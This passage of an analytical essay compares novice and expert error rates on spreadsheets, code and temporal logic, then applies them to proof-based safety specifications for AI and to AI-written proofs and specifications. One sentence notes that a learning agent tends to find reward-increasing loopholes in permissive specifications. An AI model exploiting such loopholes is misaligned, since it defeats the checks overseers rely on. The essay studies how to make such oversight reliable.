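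The precondition was also the part that the reward checked least. The AI judge of overall quality was instructed to leave restrictions on the input to the precondition, but not to check that they were there, and the tests tried only a few forbidden inputs. This plausibly explains the pattern, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it is unproven because nobody reviewed specifications from models trained with a better check. A missing input restriction is a fairly safe error, since it requires a program to handle more inputs than necessary, whereas a missing "always" lets a machine do things it shouldn't.

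## Why practice removes some errors and leaves others

In the results so far, practice seems to reduce some kinds of error more than others. Students stop misusing loops and misreading "until", but people with years of experience still leave things out. Greater care alone doesn't seem to explain this, because it should reduce every kind of error by about the same amount. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each predicts something different about which experience should help.

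### Errors of knowledge and errors of execution

James Reason's distinction between mistakes, slips and lapses suggests one explanation. Many mistakes happen because people don't know something, so learning should remove them. Slips and lapses happen to people who know what to do. Reason thought them typical of skilled work, because practised people pay little attention to familiar steps and can follow a habit when the situation calls for something else.

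In a 1974 study that Panko describes, Rasmussen and Jensen watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time, the electricians only needed practical skills, such as using a voltmeter. When those weren't enough, they applied rules they had learned, such as checking first that the device is plugged in. If no rule fitted, they had to reason from their general knowledge of electronics, which is slow and error-prone. An electrician who has learned more rules through practice has to reason this way less often, but can still misread the voltmeter.

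Driving is about as well practised as any skill, yet Panko cites a study in which drivers hit the wrong pedal about once an hour. The study's director had worried that the error would be too rare to measure.

People usually notice slips. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of a driver who starts a car three times a day and tries to put the key in upside down 1% of the time, or about once a month. The driver always corrects the mistake. Panko, in his 2008 paper on human error, estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of slips and lapses, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no errors in the overall model, such as omissions.

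He calls these numbers rough, and the figure for lapses can't apply to every lapse. He later classified forgetting the crew size in the wall task as a lapse, and students rarely caught errors in their finished wall models. A better predictor of detection may be whether the error leaves something visibly wrong on the screen.

In *From Bugs to Breakthroughs*, Just, Schantong and Siegmund (2025) followed 13 students through a second programming course. Most already knew C or Python and were learning Java. The researchers tested and fixed each program until it passed, recording every error they found.

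The researchers counted three main types of error. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language, for instance with an extra bracket. A semantic error breaks its rules of meaning, for instance by using a variable that the program never declared. With a logic error, the program obeys the language's rules but does the wrong thing, such as reporting that 4 is a prime number.

| Task | Programs | Syntax errors | Semantic errors | Logic errors |
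| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 111 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 29 | 217 | 45 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 105 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

Just and colleagues conclude that syntax and semantic errors almost vanished while logic errors remained. This fairly describes the mix of errors, but logic errors also fell by 86% between tasks 3 and 7. Much of that drop came from fewer errors with particular concepts. Errors with classes (Java's templates for objects) fell from 42 in task 3 to 5 in task 4, and errors with graphs (networks of connected items) fell from 11 in task 6 to 1 in task 7.

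One type of logic error, functions that did only part of what they should, didn't follow this pattern. There were 11 in task 2 and 12 in task 7, where they made up most of the remaining logic errors. This fits the idea that people learn concepts but continue to leave things out. However, tasks 5 and 6 had only two between them, so task 7 may just have had more parts to forget.

With so few students, one person can change the totals a lot. One student made 66 of the 152 errors in task 3, and another made 95 errors in task 2 and dropped out after the next task. But the median also fell from 12 errors to 3 among the nine students who submitted both task 2 and task 7, so the improvement wasn't only due to weak students leaving. Practice may not explain all of the improvement either, because the tasks differed and the students could use code from generative AI.

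### How much can better knowledge reduce the total?

Panko reports that in an experiment he and Halverson published in 2001, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. ("Logic error" here means a wrong formula, which is narrower than its meaning in the study of Java students.) If experience halved the logic errors and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about 22%.

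More generally, if one type makes up a share s of the novices' errors, and experience removes a fraction r of that type, then

error ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − s × r)

With logic errors at 45% of the total, halving them would give a ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.5), or about 1.3, and removing them all would give 1.8. In the collection of spreadsheets by 82 people, only 28% of the errors were logic errors, so halving them would cut the total by 14%, and removing them all would give a ratio of 1.4.

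Given these limits, the simplest version of the explanation, that experience corrects only wrong formulas, cannot account for an error ratio of about 2 on spreadsheet tasks with either mix. Experienced people presumably also avoid some omissions or catch more slips.

Experience could also teach people to check their work. The students in Allwood's study sometimes looked back over a calculation without suspecting an error, and Panko notes that these checks often caught errors the students had missed when looking for a specific problem. Someone who has learned to check this way would catch slips as well as mistakes.

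### Is there a plateau at two to one?

Panko argues that error rates fall at first but soon reach a floor, and that novices make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people. His main evidence is a table from the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which engineers use to estimate the chance of human error in nuclear plants. They start with a normal error rate for the task and multiply it by a number that depends on the conditions:

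| Level of stress | Step-by-step task: skilled | Step-by-step task: novice | Dynamic task: skilled | Dynamic task: novice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

A step-by-step task follows a written procedure. A dynamic task involves diagnosing problems, making decisions and keeping track of several things at once. Very low stress raises the error rate because bored people become less alert.

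In this table, stress affects error rates more than experience does. If the normal error rate for a dynamic task is 1%, moderately high stress raises it to 5% for a skilled worker and 10% for a novice. A novice under optimum stress has a rate of 2%.

In their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann state that they based the multipliers on their own judgement and might change them as data became available. They thought a factor of two might be too low for maintenance workers, who learned mostly on the job. For extremely high stress, they assumed no difference between novices and experienced staff, even though they knew of some data showing that experienced people did better.

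Swain and Guttmann's novices were qualified staff with less than six months in the post, not beginners. A reactor operator needed three years of experience in nuclear plants to qualify. Swain and Guttmann call the six-month cutoff arbitrary.

The handbook has only two levels of skill, so a worker with seven months in the job gets the same multiplier as one with twenty years. It therefore can't support Panko's reading that error rates don't fall appreciably after about six months.

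Panko also says that a ratio of about 2 is common in other fields. He cites five studies from 1975 to 1988, on tasks including typing, revising text and reading X-rays, but gives none of their figures. The comparisons in earlier sections only partly support him. The ratio was about 1.7 or 1.8 for Wiedenbeck's programmers, for Bishop and McDaid's professionals on formula errors, and for Greenman's researchers writing temporal logic. But it was about 3 for people repairing Alloy models, 3 or 4 for people reasoning in Z, and nearly 5 for Soloway's students.

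If you know nothing else about the task, it is reasonable to guess that novices fail twice as often as experienced people, but the ratio depends on who counts as a novice and how hard the task is. When Mansoor's participants had to describe adding an item to a linked list, all eight novices and six of the eight experienced people failed, a ratio of 1.3. Because every novice failed, the ratio couldn't have been higher unless fewer experienced people had failed.

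Other methods for estimating human error give larger effects for some kinds of preparation. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the numbers in SPAR-H, a later nuclear method. The 1995 version of SPAR-H changes the estimated error rate twofold for experience and tenfold for training.

SPAR-H takes its multipliers for poor training from the handbook's figures for people under stress. The tenfold effect of poor training is therefore another judgement, and it doesn't show that training matters five times as much as experience.

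The HEART method, which several industries use, is more closely tied to published experiments. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed some 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their standards, such as having at least ten people in each condition. HEART's worst-case assumption is that being unfamiliar with a task makes an error about 17 times as likely. Bell and Williams kept most of the original multipliers when they found nothing to contradict them, so the figure of 17 may not have much new support.

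An accountant with thirty years of experience can still be unfamiliar with a particular task, such as writing temporal logic. If HEART is even roughly right, learning the task greatly reduces errors, but a comparison of people who already know it would not show this.

The programming studies are better evidence for a plateau than the handbook is. Sheppard found no correlation between professionals' years of experience and their performance, and Vinter found that proficient users of Z did as well as experts. But people can appear to stop improving for other reasons.

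Selection can hide some of the benefit of practice. Swain and Guttmann describe an unpublished 1962 study in which L. W. Rook analysed six months of defect records from a large factory. With the extremes left out, the worst workers made about twice as many defects as the best. Swain and Guttmann point out that managers usually retrain, move or dismiss people who do badly, and promote those who do very well. If the best programmers become managers, those still programming after twenty years will look less skilled than twenty years of practice could have made them.

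Age may also hide some of the benefit of experience. Bell and Williams estimate that people make about 16% more errors on tasks involving recall, recognition and detection for every ten years of age. Over twenty years that is about a third more errors, enough to cancel a 25% reduction from experience. It is uncertain whether this applies to writing programs, since programmers can look things up and run tests.

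### Practice with and without feedback

K. Anders Ericsson explained the plateau differently. He argued that people improve through deliberate practice, which means repeating exercises designed to correct a particular weakness and getting feedback on them. Ordinary work seldom provides this. Most people become good enough to do the job, then stop paying attention to how they do it and stop improving.

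The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for people to learn what tends to follow from what, and people must have had enough practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, while people picking stocks generally can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

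Programming languages and formal logic are perfectly regular, so they meet the first condition. Feedback varies by type of error. A compiler, which translates code for the machine, rejects code with a missing bracket within seconds. If a builder's spreadsheet leaves out half the labour cost, it still produces a plausible bid, and the builder may lose money without ever connecting the loss to the omission.

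This predicts that the errors a machine reports will disappear first, as they did among the Java students. Just and colleagues recommended an editor that flags syntax errors and many semantic ones, and they gave marks only for programs that compiled. The low counts therefore show that students could fix these errors after a warning. The students may have typed far more of them than they submitted.

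No student had an exceptionally high count twice, and Just and colleagues also suggest that this was because feedback on a bad program made students pay more attention. They might be right, but luck would produce the same pattern. Someone whose worst result came partly from a bad week will usually do better on the next task, even without feedback.

Years in a job also provide little practice with rare situations. Nuclear operators rehearsed emergencies in a simulator during their training but seldom afterwards. Some plant staff told Swain and Guttmann that operators remained highly skilled at a procedure they had performed in their last training session, possibly many months earlier. Swain and Guttmann strongly disagreed because they expected the skill to decay. A programmer who handles a tricky case once a year might have the same problem.

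The main objection to Ericsson comes from *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), which combined the results of many studies. Deliberate practice accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in performance in games, music and sport, but only about 1% in professions.

This is a serious problem for the claim that deliberate practice explains most differences between professionals, though practice may still affect their performance. If every surgeon has trained for ten years, hours of training will explain little of the difference between surgeons, even though they all needed training to operate safely.

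Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. If he was right, the 1% figure is unreliable, but there is then little evidence that deliberate practice works in professions. Practice had a larger effect in activities where people can predict what will happen, as you would expect from Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

For spreadsheets and code, the narrower claim about feedback seems safer than Ericsson's general theory. Panko notes that Allwood's students never suspected many of the errors they left in their work. Someone who doesn't notice an error can repeat it for years without learning to avoid it.

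### Harder work and faster work

Experienced people may have improved but used their added skill for something other than accuracy. In real projects, they may take on harder changes, which can make them look no better than novices. But harder changes can't explain the weak results in experiments where everyone had the same task.

Experts could also be working faster. Suppose a novice writes 20 formulas an hour and gets 4% of them wrong, while an expert writes 40 and gets 2% wrong. Both make 0.8 errors an hour, so a manager who counts errors per week would see no difference, although the novice's error rate per formula is twice the expert's. If working at that pace raises the expert's error rate to 3%, the novice's rate is only about 1.3 times as high, and the expert makes 1.2 errors an hour, more than the novice.

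Bell and Williams estimate that time pressure can multiply errors by up to about 11, compared with about 1.4 for boredom. Panko reports that people inspecting code do best at about 100 lines an hour and find fewer errors when they go faster. An expert who can comfortably read 300 lines an hour may therefore have to slow down to benefit from knowing more.

Employers may encourage speed without meaning to, because they can see when someone finishes a spreadsheet but not how many errors it contains. Rook thought a factory would weed out slow workers if it cared most about output, and careless ones if it cared most about defects. By the same reasoning, an office that rewards only speed would keep its fast workers, and they would have little reason to slow down.

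Galletta's spreadsheet experts fit this explanation, since they were faster than novices but found no more formula errors. Wiedenbeck's expert programmers, however, were both faster and more accurate than novices, and Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected more errors than students in about three-quarters of the time. These experts could still have traded some accuracy for speed, but they remained more accurate than the less experienced groups.

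The experiments by Dieste and colleagues are evidence against speed as the main explanation. Most participants ran out of time, so faster participants should have completed more work. But years in industry predicted little improvement in productivity, although that estimate was imprecise. A direct test would set the same pace for novices and experts, or pay both groups only for accuracy. None of the experiments covered here did either.

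### Project experience and education

Experience on a project seems to help more than years in a career. Years of programming in education may also help more than years in industry, though the evidence for this is weak. An explanation that predicts both results still has an advantage over one that predicts neither.

Faster work and harder tasks poorly explain the benefit of knowing a project well. Developers with that knowledge are the most likely to get the project's hardest changes and probably work quickly on familiar code, so both explanations predict that they would appear more error-prone. These explanations better explain why some studies found no benefit from experience, or even apparent harm.

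Feedback explains the effect of education well, because teachers set exercises and mark them, but it explains the effect of project experience less convincingly. Linux bugs lasted more than a year on average, so feedback on them was slow, though reviewers and automatic tests catch other errors sooner. Feedback on people's own code also doesn't explain why, in Linux and Xorg, time on the project predicted bugs better than lines committed did.

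Missing knowledge explains both results more simply. A course teaches people what a loop or a logical operator does, and time on a project teaches them how that program fits together. They can learn the program by reading code and talking to colleagues as well as by writing code. This also explains why error rates level off once people know most of what the task requires, and rise again when they change projects.

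This explanation is probably the best of the four, but project histories don't provide a proper test of it because they don't separate mistakes from slips and lapses. Linux developers now record which change introduced a fault, so researchers could contact that change's author soon after someone finds the fault and ask what went wrong. If knowledge makes the difference, newcomers should make many more mistakes than veterans but only slightly more slips and lapses. If veterans mainly use their experience to work faster, they should make at least as many slips per change as newcomers.

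## What the evidence implies for formal AI specifications written by experts

Some AI safety researchers hope that developers will be able to prove powerful AI systems safe before using them. A proof covers only what its specification requires, so experts would have to write or at least approve that specification.

### Safety by proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI will satisfy the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give this kind of assurance. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

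Under this scheme nobody has to trust the AI, or even understand it, because it can submit a proof with its plan and a small program can check the proof. As Kleppmann points out about software, it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who don't expect a logician to write out human values, rank ways of getting a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 5, AI writes the parts and people audit all of them. At level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand, and a level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every situation.

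Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as one that keeps a drone inside a safe region. Specifications get harder to write as a system's work becomes more open-ended. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, you would need to predict what people will do with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so that safety doesn't depend on a single formula.

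*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) restates the aims of a British government research programme that grew out of these ideas. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann writes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its aims have also become more modest. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks, but Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

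### The critics

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but the proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing. Much of Dickson's argument concerns world models, but some of it concerns specifications. To prove that a chatbot won't spread misinformation, for instance, you have to define misinformation, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

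A commenter on Dickson's article illustrates the problem with two examples. A programmer can specify that a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but it's unclear how they would specify that a program never sets off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere else on the internet. They would need to know all the ways the rest of the world can break, and skill in logic doesn't help much with that.

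Steve Omohundro, whose proposal Dickson criticises, answered that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. His examples are mostly limited properties, such as hardware not leaking cryptographic keys. This is a good answer for level 3 specifications, but it doesn't explain how to write a level 6 one. Another critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the idea that people will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Taken literally, this criticism is too strong, since AI has now proved useful security properties of real software. It is more plausible as a prediction about properties like "harms nobody".

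### A specification with a hundred clauses

Suppose that a safety specification has 100 clauses, each stating one requirement, and that the author has the same independent chance of getting each one wrong. The formula for spreadsheet cells, P = 1 − (1 − e)^N, then gives:

| Error rate per clause | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 2.5% (half) | 2.5 | 92% |
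| 0.5% (a tenth) | 0.5 | 39% |

Nobody has measured the error rate for AI safety specifications. A rate of 5% would be close to the laboratory rates for spreadsheet cells but much lower than the rate found for temporal logic, where the researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested got 28% of short formulas wrong without tools.

If experienced people make half as many errors as novices, which is roughly what many of the experiments found, they still have a 92% chance of making at least one error. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would need an error rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the novices' rate. The largest difference between novices and experienced people in the experiments was about fivefold.

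Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the world model. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proved safe should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An error in the specification would reduce that probability further.

Assuming that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic, because errors cluster. Suppose that nine authors in ten get 1% of clauses wrong, while the tenth has misunderstood an operator and gets 41% wrong. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a specification contains an error falls from 99.4% to 67%.

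The worst specifications would also be easy to find. A reviewer who checks ten random clauses by the tenth author and recognises 60% of errors, Panko's average for people checking spreadsheets, has a 94% chance of noticing at least one error. The same check would rarely find an error in the other authors' specifications, although most of those would contain one too.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose that only one in five could let the system do something dangerous. With an overall error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one dangerous error is 63%. Halving the error rate lowers that chance to 39%, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 10%. Experience helps more under these assumptions, because the chance of a dangerous error doesn't start out close to certainty.

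It would be unwise, however, to assume that most errors are harmless. People often notice when a clause is too strict, because the system can't do its job, but a clause that is too permissive may cause no trouble in testing. People who write and check temporal logic tend to err on the permissive side. A learning agent also searches for whatever earns the most reward, so if a loophole increases reward, the agent is more likely than chance to find it.

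### What experts can do besides making fewer errors

The calculation assumes 100 clauses, but an expert may be able to write a shorter specification. With an error rate of 2.5% per clause, a specification of 20 clauses has a 40% chance of containing an error, compared with 92% for 100 clauses. This reduction in length helps about as much as reducing a novice's error rate tenfold. An expert can get a similar benefit by taking 80 of the 100 clauses from templates that others have already tested. These benefits are real only if nothing important is missing and the templates fit.

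Experts may also be better at deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Somebody has to decide whether the proof should cover memory safety, the order in which items leave the queue, or something else. They must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory, and which operations to assume another process can interrupt. A beginner might not realise that these are choices. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this takes expertise, but the example is convincing.

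Another advantage is skill with tools. The logicians who formalised dangerous driving situations routinely checked their drafts against generated examples, a habit that is probably quicker to teach than logic.

Employers could also select people by measured skill instead of years of experience. If scores follow a bell curve, Klobas and McGill's spreadsheet study suggests that the top tenth of applicants on a knowledge test would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in rated quality, while the tenth with the most years of use would average about 0.3 above it.

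An employer could test applicants' temporal logic by giving them English sentences to translate and having a program check whether their formulas are equivalent to the correct ones. That would measure the relevant skill directly, at least for requirements that are already clear.

### Why AI objectives are hard to get good at

Most experts would be new to writing AI specifications. An engineer who has specified aircraft controllers for twenty years has never had to define harm for a chatbot, and neither has a professor of logic. If much of the benefit of experience comes from knowing a particular project, little of that benefit will carry over. Siu and colleagues also found that confidence didn't track correctness among people familiar with formal methods, so an expert's confidence won't reliably show whether they are struggling.

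A more basic problem is the limited feedback on errors in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that programmers can test code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. An error in an AI objective may also take years to cause harm, in a situation its author never considered. Even then, people may blame the training or the world model instead of the objective.

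Bridge building offers a more hopeful comparison. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while modern bridges fail at a rate of less than 0.4% per decade. This improvement of at least 60-fold is far larger than any difference between novices and experts in the experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of engineering. The collapses must also have helped, because everyone could see them and engineers could study what went wrong. Specification writers could improve in the same way, but perhaps not quickly enough if the first serious failure involves a very powerful system.

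### How much a second person adds

Checking can reduce errors more than experience does. A check that finds 60% of errors cuts the number by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than the typical difference between novices and experienced people. If further checkers each find 60% of whatever errors remain, the chance that a 100-clause specification still contains an error falls like this:

| Number of checks | Author with a 5% error rate | Author with a 2.5% error rate |
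| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.4% | 92% |
| 1 | 87% | 63% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 15% |

A less reliable author with two checks does better than a more reliable one with a single check. A more reliable author with two checks is best, and an organisation doesn't have to choose between the better author and the second check unless experts are too scarce to provide both.

People can also write a specification together. *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001) compared people working alone with groups of three on the same kind of task. The groups made 78% fewer errors, a larger difference than most of the experiments found between novices and experienced people.

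The groups could still have done better. Panko and Halverson compared them with nominal groups, which are imaginary teams made up of people who worked alone. Suppose that 30% of individuals forget a particular cost. If a team avoids the error whenever any one member would have, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of teams of three will forget it, a reduction of 91%. In a real group, the one person who remembers the cost may not notice that it's missing, or may not persuade the others.

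A pleasant review meeting is poor evidence that a specification is correct. The groups that worked together most smoothly, had the most satisfied members and had the loosest leadership were significantly more likely to make errors. Their members may not have challenged each other enough, or they may have got along because they hadn't noticed any problems to argue about.

The figures in the table also depend on each checker missing different errors. In a 1986 study, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption. They ran a million tests on each of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two of them failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent.

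Suppose that a fifth of errors are invisible to every checker, perhaps because everyone misreads "until" in the same way, and that each checker finds 75% of the rest. One checker still finds 60% of all errors. But after three checks on the work of the author with a 5% error rate, the chance that an error remains is 66%, compared with 27% if the checkers missed errors independently. Adding more checkers can't bring it below 63%.

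Knight and Leveson studied students' programs, so their tenfold figure may not apply to experts' specifications. However, there is no obvious reason why experts would avoid making the same errors as each other. They often learn from the same textbooks, and everyone in Vinter's pilot study made the same error in Z. A logician and a railway engineer watching a simulated train are probably less likely to miss the same errors than two logicians reading the formula.

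### When AI writes the proofs

By late 2026, AI could write proofs on a scale no team of experts could match. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries, so specifying it was easy compared with proving it. For an AI system, specifying what counts as safe may be harder than proving that the system meets the specification.

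Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries also needed little new specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, for any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software automatically converted existing tests into the formal specifications. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

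This is an excellent example of reusing a tested pattern. It also shows a limit of such patterns, because a library could return wrong answers and still satisfy its specification if the original test didn't check the answers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but has little confidence in a system just because somebody calls it "formally verified", since people use the phrase for many different things.

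### When AI writes the specifications

AI can also write specifications, and it makes two kinds of error with very different consequences. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to complete the annotations that VeriFast, a verification program, needs. Some annotations form a function's contract, which states what the function requires and guarantees. Others are hints that help the verifier find a proof. One function in the paper has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of hints.

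Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification, and 94% of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of this type of verifier. The contracts kept their intended meaning about 92% of the time. A changed contract is more dangerous than a failed verification, which the verifier reports, because the verifier may accept a function that satisfies the wrong contract. The programs averaged five functions each, so if every contract had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, about a third of such programs would contain at least one wrong contract.

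Even the 92% may overstate how well the models write specifications, because some of the inputs already included formal contracts that the models only had to leave unchanged. But the best model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have long since overtaken it. These presumably know more about VeriFast, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better at deciding what a function should do.

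Later work suggests that this second problem remains. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 on faulty programs. If a program should return the position of the first 7 in a list but returns the last, a model given the code may write a specification that requires the last 7, and the verifier will then accept the faulty program. Specifications that the faulty program failed were more common. But when a specification let a bug through, it was usually because the code had misled the model rather than because the specification was too weak.

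Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was grammatical and consistent with the requirement. Stronger models made fewer grammatical errors but wrote more complicated specifications, which were harder to classify as right or wrong. About 42% of GPT-5.5's grammatical specifications fell into a leftover category that the researchers interpret cautiously. If this continues, better models could write specifications that are harder for people to check.

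An AI-written specification can also make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise the incorrect step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote a theorem in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved despite the wrong answer. In another study they cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of its mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

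### What is left for the expert to check

Developers could ask an AI to review the specifications first. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for 527 programming problems and then judged its own work. Test cases showed that 191 of the specifications (36%) were wrong:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the test cases | 310 | 26 |
| Failed at least one test case | 49 | 142 |

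The AI judge caught 74% of the faulty specifications. Of the 359 it accepted, 49 (14%) were wrong. If a human expert then caught 60% of those 49 and rejected no correct specifications, about 6% of the remaining specifications would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because the errors that an AI judge misses may be harder than average to catch, and the test cases may have missed some errors.

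Asking the same model several times may add little. In a small, contrived experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known points. In all five runs it raised an irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the function correct. The share of runs that detected a bug ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required and which model family reviewed it. A model from another company might therefore help, but someone who knows the field might help more.

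Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each Lean specification agreed, and this exposed errors in 31 specifications that tests and AI judges had accepted. Their human reviewer then found other errors that these proofs couldn't expose.

Experts may also do better when they supply examples of correct behaviour than when they read formulas. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks of training succeeded in 86% of the verification tasks they attempted with an AI tool. The researchers had supplied tests that would pass only with a correct specification, so somebody had already decided what the program should do. A railway expert could write such tests for a train without knowing temporal logic.

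AI can help with this earlier stage too, by finding questions that the expert forgot to answer. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simulation of how knowledge spreads among inventors. Their draft specification set the chance that a group makes a new discovery at

discoveries the group already owns ÷ all discoveries so far

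An AI reviewer noticed that the first step of the simulation would divide zero by zero, because everyone starts with no discoveries. It found this and several ambiguities in the specification before anyone wrote code, and the program then worked at the first attempt. Abu Nassar and Farchi report that reviewing the specification first took a sixth as long as correcting the program by trial and error had. Much of that saving may have come from practice, since the earlier attempt had already produced the same simulation.
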